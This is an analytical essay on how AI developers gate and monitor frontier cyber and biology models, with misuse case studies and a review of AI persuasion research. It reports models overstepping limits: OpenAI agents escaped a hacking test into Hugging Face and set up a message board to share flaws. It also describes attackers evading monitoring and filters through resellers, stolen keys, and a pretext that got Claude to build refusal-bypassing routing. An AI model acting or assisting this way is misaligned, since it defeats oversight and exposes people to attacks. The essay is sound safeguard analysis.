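Admission to a cyber programme does not give users access to restricted biology capabilities. Anthropic keeps its biology safeguards on in every tier of the Cyber Verification Program, and both companies run separate schemes for the life sciences.

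OpenAI offers vetted organisations its general models for biology through *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. Applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and the research must fit the institution's mission. The terms also cover controls against malicious insiders, such as regular access reviews, and a named person to oversee the programme. Customers must report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. For a related scheme, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI considers biosafety and security controls at select institutions that already have service agreements with it.

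OpenAI reserves its most capable biology model, GPT-Rosalind, for another group of users. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes sponsored access for trusted developers building defences such as early-warning systems, and access for selected US government and allied partners. Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use the model to screen mutant enzymes faster, partly for treatments and partly to study emerging biological threats. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which works on vaccines against epidemics, also has access.

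Anthropic's counterpart is the Life Sciences Verification Program. In August 2026 Anthropic was still working with the US government to set up access to Mythos-class models for life scientists, and had enrolled the first participants. It was also offering 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists, after checking that each applicant led research at an academic or non-profit institution. Biologists who passed that check could still use only Opus-class models for their professional work, so Anthropic evidently did not think a confirmed research post was enough to lift the biology filter. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, that model is now available to vetted organisations for both cybersecurity and life-science research.

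These checks are best at excluding an amateur with no laboratory and no institution to vouch for them. But Anthropic tightened its biology filters partly because it feared well-resourced attackers, who are much more likely to pass. A state laboratory with a covert weapons programme may have a real address, qualified staff and a public mission to study disease. For attackers like this, *m* is close to *a* in the formula above, so the check hardly lowers the malicious share.

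OpenAI says its questions help to distinguish "credible, well-governed life-sciences users" from people with no legitimate scientific need. But scientists in a covert programme at a respected institute could describe a real vaccine project on the form and use the same access for something else.

A developer can verify that an institution exists and that a named person is responsible for its use of the model. The developer then has someone to question and an account to close. OpenAI also makes customers liable for certain losses if someone uses their credentials in breach of the terms. A company with a reputation to protect has good reason to take this seriously, but a government that is already hiding a weapons programme probably doesn't.

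Among governments, allowing access only to the United States and its allies is a cruder test that may work better against hostile states, but it also excludes honest public-health agencies elsewhere. OpenAI accepts applications to the developers' programme from anywhere, so it still has to judge each applicant's institution and project.

### Insiders, stolen accounts and the model itself

Approved users may rarely do harm, since a testing firm has given its name and would probably lose its business if it attacked someone without permission. But the developer approves an organisation, and one dishonest employee can misuse its access. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore let administrators choose which staff get the extra capabilities. Anthropic allows only members of the team named in the application to use Red Team or Specialized Access, and OpenAI leaves Daybreak's reduced refusals off by default.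 These measures reduce the number of employees who could misuse the access but can't identify a dishonest one.

Approval also makes an account more valuable to a thief. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September, and it lets an organisation's own software connect to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved network addresses. Anthropic limits access keys to seven days, so a stolen one stops working within a week. That may still give a thief enough time to do harm, since SpecterOps, a security company, told OpenAI that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had failed to resolve over weeks.

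thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Openai daybreak security ai* reports that at least a few unauthorised parties gained access to Claude Mythos, although Anthropic had shared it only privately. Keeping the list of verified users short makes such leaks less likely, but a safety case still has to account for them.

A model that acts outside its instructions may cause harm even if the customer is honest and the account is secure. OpenAI acknowledges that reduced safeguards add risk from misalignment as well as misuse. Axios reported in August that the company was still investigating how its own tools had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two OpenAI employees said that the agents had created a message board to tell one another about flaws they had found. GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved. Checking customers' identities does not prevent this kind of failure, so OpenAI urges customers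 to isolate their agents and use an automatic reviewer that can block dangerous actions.

### The case for letting defenders go first

Trusted access can also strengthen defence. Differential access means shaping who gets a powerful capability, and when, so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers.

The argument's premise is that attackers will eventually get similar capabilities. They can use open-weight models that are slightly behind the best ones, steal a leading model or, if they work for a government, build their own. Denying a capability to everyone may delay attackers, but defenders benefit from the delay only if they have some other way to prepare. If defenders get the capability first, they can use the time to find and fix flaws.

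How tightly developers should restrict access depends on how dangerous the capability is. They can release a weak one openly and encourage defenders to adopt it, limit a stronger one to users who pass checks, and refuse access to the most dangerous by default, with a few exceptions. Which defenders get access depends on how safely each can handle the tool and how many other people its work protects. A company that makes software for thousands of hospitals may meet both criteria, while a small hospital may need the help just as badly but have nobody who can secure the account.

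Project Glasswing applies this reasoning. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the programme was meant to give organisations securing the most critical software time to fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors. It has grown from roughly 50 partners to about 200, including open-source security foundations. In August, Anthropic was still working with the US government to add members, focusing on organisations that protect critical infrastructure and can meet strict security requirements.

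The benefit of giving defenders access first depends on how quickly they can act, and open-source projects have fixed flaws far more slowly than Glasswing has found them. Volunteers maintain much of this software in their spare time, without the engineers that large companies have to deal with the findings. Anthropic has responded with $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source projects, on top of $4 million in earlier donations. Part of the money is for patching known flaws.

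The argument also depends on the restrictions delaying attackers. If a rival sells a comparable model with weaker checks, or publishes its weights, defenders may have very little time to prepare. That would be a reason to admit more defenders sooner, even if it means admitting a few more malicious users.

### Who gets left out

Independent researchers can get Defense Access from Anthropic or Daybreak Blue from OpenAI, but they can't apply for the higher tiers. Defense Access includes Mythos 5.2, but only with defensive permissions. Individuals with Daybreak Blue still get the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, so they gain nothing from it on OpenAI's newest models. A small testing firm without a well-known credential can apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year and has at least two certified testers, a requirement that excludes anyone who works alone,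 regardless of skill.

Both companies offer money to defenders with few resources. OpenAI's *Daybreak* promises $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for groups such as local governments, community banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers. Subsidies don't help a solo penetration tester who could pay for access but can't qualify for it.

Developers can also sell the results of a model's work without giving customers direct access to the model. Anthropic argues that the risk is greatest when users can steer the model directly, and much lower when they receive only a patch or an alert. Its Claude Security product uses Mythos 5 to scan a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes. A company can use the product without qualifying for direct access to Mythos.

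A scanning product probably reduces risk, since the customer can't ask for an exploit, though a list of unpatched flaws is useful to an attacker too. Anthropic intends the scans for code that customers own, but someone who obtained another company's code might try to submit it as their own. The product also doesn't help researchers whose job is to develop exploits.

When another company builds a product on the model, that company's customers may never go through the developer's checks. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service or product. A security firm may have its own staff use Claude and give clients finished work that the staff have reviewed. The firm may also apply to build a defensive product whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

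OpenAI forbids customers from reselling Daybreak or building it into their own products, except through a partner programme with companies such as Accenture, Cisco and CrowdStrike. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (OpenAI, 2026) says that access to the model stays with the partner, which agrees the limits of each job with the client. These rules keep the model away from unchecked customers, but OpenAI then relies on the partner to notice when a client requests a test of a system that the client has no right to attack.

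### Who decides who is legitimate

A company that controls access to the best security tools has considerable power over who can defend themselves well. OpenAI acknowledged this concern in April, when it wrote that it would be neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Its answer was to use clear, objective criteria and automate the checks over time.

Identity checks fit that answer well, but the current rules leave much more to judgement. OpenAI considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which favours established firms and is hard to measure objectively. It says neither a contract nor a purchase guarantees access. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but the same company makes the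 decision.

Some discretion is hard to avoid. If a company published an exact checklist and admitted everyone who met it, attackers would know which documents to forge. But discretion makes mistakes and favouritism hard for outsiders to detect.

Government involvement brings in a body with public responsibilities and access to intelligence that a company may lack. For Specialized Access, however, that body is the US government, and the operator of a foreign power grid may have good reasons not to describe the grid's weaknesses to another country. Governments also apply to OpenAI for access. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reports, citing a source familiar with the programme, that they go through the same vetting as commercial customers. A government agency can usually prove its identity easily, but that does little to show whether it wants the model for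 defence or for spying.

Outsiders scrutinize the models more than the process for admitting users. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute to test its capabilities and safeguards. Those tests can reveal what a malicious user could do with the model, but not how many admitted users are malicious.

### What the companies have published about results

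OpenAI's figures come from work with outside specialists, including the security firm Trail of Bits, on 65 open-source projects. It reports 1,885 findings and 661 patches, of which maintainers accepted 458, or about 69 per cent. Accepted patches are better evidence of benefit than a count of findings, because a maintainer judged each one worth having. But experts checked the models' work before it reached the maintainers, so the figures are weak evidence of what thousands of individually approved users achieve.

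These figures also measure only benefits. OpenAI published them without saying how many approved users misused their access, how many accounts were stolen or how many honest applicants it turned away. Anthropic's counts of flaws found through Glasswing also lack this information. Without it, outsiders can't estimate either *a* or *m* in the formula. The companies could roughly estimate *a* from their own records, but *m* is harder even for them, because they can count only the malicious users they have caught.

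## Watching for misuse after access is given

Filters miss some attacks and identity checks admit some attackers, so developers also watch how people use their models. The safety argument is that developers will find the misuse that gets through and stop it before it causes serious harm.

### A race against the attacker

The argument depends on timing. Counting from the moment the misuse begins, it needs

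*T*(detect) + *T*(respond) < *T*(harm)

The first term is the time until the developer notices the misuse. The second is the time the developer then takes to act, for instance by closing the account. The third is the time until the misuse causes serious harm.

Anthropic's plan for handling jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 relies on the premise that delaying attackers gives the developer time to notice them. If a filter takes an attacker two weeks of work to bypass, the developer has two weeks to notice the attempts.

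If a developer notices most attacks within a day but never notices one in ten, the premise still fails for that tenth. The response also has to work, and closing an account achieves little if its owner opens another or already has what they wanted.

### Long intrusions, quick thefts and advice

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The time available to react varied greatly from one operation to another.

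In spring 2026 a single French-speaking hacktivist, someone who hacks for political ends, used Claude to attack European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. The attacks went on for a month and relied entirely on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. The attacker tracked 42 targets, got into at least 14 of them, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions from one campaign-management platform. Monitoring is most likely to help against an operation like this, because a developer that notices after a week can still protect the later victims, though not the early ones.

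Data theft can be much faster. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment not to leak it, went from first access to bulk theft within hours at one software company. In another case, they used one stolen developer token to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A team that reviewed alerts each morning would have found both attacks after the data was gone, and nobody can recall copied data. The developer may be able to act earlier if it can spot the preparation. One affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys, which takes longer than three hours and looks odd from the start.

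Biological advice fits the formula badly. In about an hour, a customer of an unauthorised reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The draft covered the hypothesis, experimental design and dosing. The project aimed to weaken a virus by deleting a gene that helps it evade the immune system, but knowing what that gene does would also help someone who wanted to strengthen a virus. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in its biology cases meant harm.

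If they had, the harm would probably have been a long way off, because someone would still have had to do the laboratory work. But the developer can't take the document back, so it has to act before the model answers. After that, it can only pass on what it knows to people with the power to intervene. They need a name and a place, and this account had a randomly generated email address and connected through anonymising servers.

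The longer a project runs, the more help a developer can withhold by ending access early. Another researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how avian influenza adapts to mammals, exchanging thousands of messages with Claude. Cutting off access partway would have denied them the later help. Anthropic's filters had already restricted the work to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and the company judged the uplift limited and mostly clerical.

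### Patterns that no single request reveals

A filter that blocks in real time judges each request as it arrives, and some misuse looks harmless one request at a time. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one works, and any single variation may look like a clumsy question.

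A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 real people during two weeks in April 2026. The studio advertised the service as fully human. Its instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app, and the deception was not visible in any single conversation.

To catch such things, a developer has to connect requests:

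1. The service stores prompts and answers for a time.
2. Automated systems search them for warning signs and link related activity across sessions and accounts.
3. Repeated warning signs raise the risk rating of an account, which can trigger stricter treatment, such as the wider refusals that OpenAI trained into GPT-6 Astra for flagged users.
4. Investigators examine the worst cases. The developer bans accounts and may alert victims, authorities or other companies.
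5. The developer uses what it learned to improve its filters.

Weak evidence can add up quickly. Suppose one account in 100,000 is malicious, and malicious accounts are three times as likely as honest ones to send a certain kind of request. After one such request, the chance that the account is malicious is still only about 3 in 100,000. Ten independent requests multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, which raises the chance to about 37 per cent.

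Real requests aren't independent, however. A penetration tester may send all ten for the same innocent reason, so a realistic score should rise more slowly. A developer that wants more certainty before it acts has to accept a longer *T*(detect), and if it waits for the tenth request, it will already have answered the first nine.

The choice of warning signs matters too. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that technical skill no longer separates the most dangerous users from the rest. The better sign is orchestration, roughly how far someone has organised the model's work into a larger automated attack. The company has updated its classifiers accordingly.

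All this monitoring assumes that each account belongs to one person, and attackers exploit that assumption. The orthopoxvirus account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. The hacktivist instead rotated among stolen keys so that the attack traffic blended in with the real owners' traffic. A ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The seven-day keys that Anthropic now requires for its vetted security users would have stopped that sooner, but most customers don't have to use them.

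### Thirty days of stored conversations

Many business customers had arranged for zero data retention, under which the service analyses a prompt and its answer and then discards them. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering this for Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5, and began storing all of those models' traffic for 30 days. The rule also applied when customers reached the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Consumers saw no change because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

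Anthropic promised not to train new models on the stored data. By default, its staff can't read the conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag. A tamper-proof log records each time they do. The system deletes the data after 30 days unless it has been flagged or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

A thirty-day retention period is long enough to catch many repeated jailbreak attempts, and is about as long as the hacktivist's whole campaign. If an attacker spread the same work over three months, the records would never all be in storage at once, though an early flag could preserve some of them.

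A recent case at Anthropic supports the rule. In May its biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform sent its traffic through the United States to get around the regional block and used a zero-retention service to hide the content. The filter worked on these requests, but only an investigation could reveal the business behind them.

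Honest customers had strong reasons to object. Banks, law firms and drug companies work under rules about who may see certain information, and storing it with another supplier can mean notifying clients and rewriting contracts. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was testing an alternative called Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI only a narrow safety signal. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that Anthropic dropped its rule less than three months after it took effect.

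### Sending the alarm to the customer

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the replacement, which the company designed with more than 100 businesses. Customers can store the activity data in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of that data for serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons capabilities and signs of stolen credentials. The flags go straight to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them.

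This keeps the review across many requests, which matters most for *T*(detect), but much of *T*(respond) now depends on the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that security teams at regulated firms will have to staff the alert queue themselves. A large bank probably has people on duty overnight, but a smaller firm may not see a weekend alert until Monday.

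The arrangement suits cases where the customer is the victim, such as when a key is stolen or an employee is dishonest, because the customer wants the misuse to stop and knows its own staff. It works badly if the customer is misusing the model, since the alarm then goes to the culprit. Anthropic can limit that risk by choosing carefully who is eligible, so the argument again depends on identity checks.

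Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases during the autumn. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention, although Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that checking each interaction separately and discarding it was not sufficient against the most sophisticated misuse. Anthropic temporarily accepted that weakness for customers it had reason to trust.

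### What a ban achieves

After banning the chikungunya platform's accounts in May, Anthropic worked with partners to take down the relay networks and informed other AI companies and government authorities. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was developing the platform from consumer subscriptions under new identities, while its users still reached Claude through zero-retention partners. The operator also changed the software so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models from other companies. Claude wrote much of that code because the operator presented it as a fix for excessive refusals.

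The ban still hindered the attacker and gave Anthropic information. But if an attacker can return in days, *T*(respond) doesn't end when the account closes, so a safety case shouldn't use the ban as its endpoint.

Two other researchers used Claude to work on venoms and toxins, partly through state-supported programmes. The biology filter let most of this work through, as designed, but Anthropic banned the researchers for connecting from unsupported regions. It concluded from such cases that the most advanced biology capabilities are safe to offer only through trusted access.

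Monitoring has worked better against covert influence campaigns, because their operators use the model to plan and write before they publish anything. Anthropic removed an account behind about 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency. By then the sites had published at least 8,913 articles, but few people had engaged with them.

### Misuse that nobody counts

Anthropic identified another influence operation only after a tip from investigators at All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group. A Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic was producing pro-Russian material for a radio station that broadcast daily. *T*(detect) was clearly longer than *T*(harm) in this case, though Anthropic's own systems might have found the account eventually.

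Threat reports can't show how common such misses are, because a developer's records contain only the misuse it detects. A rise from 400 bans to 800 could mean that misuse doubled, that detection improved, or some of each. Anthropic also warns that its published cases "aren't typical misuse", since it chose the most notable and novel.

A developer can roughly estimate *d* from operations that outsiders discover. If independent investigators exposed 20 operations and the developer already knew about 15, it might guess that it catches three-quarters of all operations. That guess would be too high if the investigators and the developer both tend to find the same conspicuous ones. The developer could also pay testers to misuse the model without warning its monitoring team, and record how long the team takes to notice. This would measure *T*(detect) directly, whereas Anthropic's accounts of hacking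 campaigns generally don't include how long each ran before the company spotted it.

The same uncertainty applies to the September report's most encouraging result, which is that Anthropic found no misuse cases involving Fable or Mythos models apart from one of illicit distillation. The models' stronger safeguards may be working, but attackers may also have preferred older models that were cheaper and less closely guarded, or used the new ones without being caught. Fable 5 had also been on sale for less than three months of the period the report covers.

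Anthropic made one search that was more systematic, examining 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it regards as adversarial. It found about 35 distinct research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This gives some idea of scale, but only among users Anthropic could already connect to those institutions.

### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

Evidence from victims can reveal misuse that a developer can't see. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced on 24 November a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined software built for authorised security testing with cheap open models or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. The NCSC added that the attackers had exploited no new weaknesses. AI had made the attacks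 faster, cheaper and more persistent.

Official figures can lag too. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), Martin reported that on 3 November officials were pointing to a surge in newly discovered flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. The two statements may not describe quite the same thing, but they suggest that even a national agency can need two months to recognise a trend.

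The rise doesn't prove that developers' monitoring has failed, because good monitoring of commercial models may push attackers towards open ones, which developers can't monitor. Resold access is a better test of monitoring, because that traffic passes through the developer's systems, disguised as someone else's.

### How long OpenAI took to notice its own models

The best-documented detection time comes from an accident. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of an internal hacking test and into Hugging Face's systems. No customer was involved, but OpenAI later published the dates:

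| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about the test environment. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline. Hacking tests resume two days later. |
| 11–13 July | The models break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses an intrusion. |
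| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate. |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its own models to the intrusion. |

The intrusion lasted about two days, and OpenAI learned of its own role about a week after it ended. By then, Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity on its own systems, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public statement. OpenAI was slower to notice even though it had complete access to its own records and no customer's privacy to protect.

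OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test, so the delay is a poor estimate of how long it would take to notice a customer misusing the model. OpenAI later ran the automatic reviewer from its commercial products on records of the incident and found that the reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. This is encouraging about detection but less so about response, because staff had investigated an alert two weeks before the intrusion and let the test continue.

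OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes changes to both. Automated monitoring now covers all reinforcement-learning training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. If the alert is among the most serious, the safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

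The last rule reverses the default used in June, when the test continued unless someone saw a reason to stop it. Work should now stop unless someone can show that it is safe to continue. If everything goes to plan, the two steps take about an hour, which is short enough to interrupt a three-hour takeover of a cloud system. But that hour begins only when a detector is triggered, so an undetected attack can run for as long as before.

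Monitoring at this level adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI has also extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all outside customers' use of Astra with tools. It found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. When an alert is unresolved, pausing a customer's work is a harder decision than pausing an experiment, because most alerts about rare misuse will be false and the customer may be defending a network at the time.

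## Persuasion, where the methods for code and biology do not carry over

Filters, identity checks and the other safeguards all depend on a feature that distinguishes harmful use from legitimate use. In hacking, that feature is the system owner's permission, and in biology it is sometimes the subject of the request. Persuasion has no such feature, because honest campaigners and propagandists both want to change people's minds and use much the same methods.

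### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as changing people's minds by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject. Manipulation bypasses that process. Simon associates it with deceit, while Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, stress exploiting people's biases and emotional weaknesses. Deception is the narrower act of causing someone to believe something false. A salesman who uses true stories of burglary to frighten a lonely pensioner into buying an alarm is manipulating the pensioner without deceiving them.

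Suppose a health service runs a chatbot for parents who are unsure about the measles vaccine. When a mother mentions side effects, the chatbot asks what worries her most, explains how rare that side effect is and how dangerous measles can be, and then addresses her next worry the same way. She books an appointment. Now suppose someone instructs the same model to convince parents of the false claim that the vaccine causes autism. It asks the same questions and answers each worry with a similar number of specific claims. The mother may find the two conversations equally helpful.

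A fact-checker can catch a false claim, but a chatbot could also put parents off by listing real side effects without saying how rare they are. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) quotes the warning that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". The health service's own chatbot could also go wrong by terrifying parents into the right decision.

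*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to this example. In it, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue either for or against it. Models that were allowed to lie moved belief substantially in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative than did those who heard the case against it. But arguing against a conspiracy produced more large changes of mind, and a later correction could undo the effect of arguing for one.

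### Against debate champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with skilled people. In the experiments on political opinions, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or AI persuader without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political.

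All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 canvassers worked for a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
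|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. They did not become significantly more persuasive. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of about 37.

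In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p and the AI raised it by about 21p.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers resurveyed participants on the political issues 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

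The results are strong evidence about a single conversation. A developer can no longer argue that its model is less persuasive in text than the people a campaign could hire. The results are much weaker evidence about harm to a whole society. The participants chose to take part and were paid, whereas many people outside a study would leave the conversation. The persuaders were also strangers to them, and the donation cost them at most £1.

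### More claims, less accuracy

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports an earlier experiment on what makes a model persuasive. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 models. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27 per cent more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point.

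Extra training also made models more persuasive. The researchers trained a second model on past conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made an 8-billion-parameter open-weight Llama model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Anyone with modest computing power could do something similar, and no developer's safeguards would apply.

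The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told a later version of GPT-4o to use information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. They estimated that a system combining the most persuasive settings would shift opinions by 15.9 points and that 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent across all the conditions they tested.

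False claims do not seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. If so, a developer could make its model more accurate without making it much less persuasive. That would help a vaccination campaign, but it also means that accuracy rules would not stop someone from using the model to argue a one-sided case with true facts.

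The *Science* experiment measured opinions, which are a poor guide to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a later study by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports sizable effects on political behaviour, but they note that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated. A developer that tests only opinions therefore has no established proxy for what a persuasive model could get people to do.

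### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday chatbot use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups:

- One group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally.
- Another group had an ordinary chatbot.
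- The remaining group had an ordinary chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question, while a single open conversation moved them by 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot make anyone sit through an open attempt at persuasion.

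This is the best evidence here about everyday use, but it covers only one policy area over eight weeks. The covert chatbot could argue only when the topic arose, so the effect may be small partly because people seldom talk to chatbots about economic policy. We can't infer from this experiment what would happen with subjects people raise every day, such as their health or relationships.

A small effect can still matter if it reaches enough people. Roughly,

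average shift in the population = share of people reached × average shift among them

If 1 per cent of voters have an open conversation that moves them by 21 points, the electorate moves by 0.21 points. A chatbot that covertly moved half of all voters by 1 point would move the electorate by 0.5 points. This comparison assumes that the chatbot pushes everyone in the same direction, whereas the one in the experiment argued against whatever each person already believed. An ordinary customer could not run a covert campaign through other people's chatbots. Only someone who controlled the service could, such as the developer, a company that had built a product on the model, or a rogue employee. Safeguards aimed at customers would not stop most of them.

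People may also fail to notice that a model has influenced them. Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, reports that 86 per cent of participants in a study by Anthropic followed Claude's advice, but only a small fraction acknowledged that it had influenced their decision. This is a reason not to rely on users to report undue influence, although following advice isn't the same as giving up a political belief.

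There is little evidence about AI persuasion outside experiments. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now, and finds no evidence of them. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) also thinks AI's advantage in the lab probably hasn't carried over to the world, but warns that we understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in hacking or mathematics. Both could be right about the present, though a shift of a point or two in public opinion would be hard to detect and trace to chatbots.

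### Why the usual safeguards fit badly

A capability can be removed only if it can be separated from the useful ones, and persuasion is even harder to separate than hacking. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of how conversations with AI weaken conspiracy beliefs, reports that belief fell by 11.6 points on a 100-point scale even when the model was not told to persuade and simply supplied relevant facts and counterarguments. This version was not detectably less effective than the openly persuasive one. Only removing the facts clearly weakened the effect. To remove this ability, a developer would have to remove the model's ability to explain things and answer objections.

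Developers can at least decline to train models specifically to persuade. That would avoid some of the gains in persuasiveness found in the *Science* study, but models could still influence people through ordinary conversation. In an experiment with voice conversations, *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that models shifted opinions even without instructions to persuade.

A classifier could flag a request to invent a doctor's testimony, but a request for the strongest case against a new tax contains nothing forbidden to detect. It might come from a student, a lobbyist or a foreign agency, and the right answer is the same essay in each case. The problem also affects testing before deployment. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026), which proposes ways to test for manipulation, concedes that a model's tendency to persuade is hard to measure on questions of opinion because no answer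 is objectively bad.

Safeguards are more promising for questions of fact. Costello and colleagues found that a simple instruction to give only accurate information made models much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, and that GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. A developer could use both the instruction and refusals against the claim that vaccines cause autism, but neither would do much about claims that are true but selective, or about disputes over values.

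A stricter filter on persuasion also creates a political problem that blocking exploit code doesn't, because a company that blocks one party's arguments is taking sides in an election. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies supplying persuasive models could tilt public debates by deciding which positions those models will argue for.

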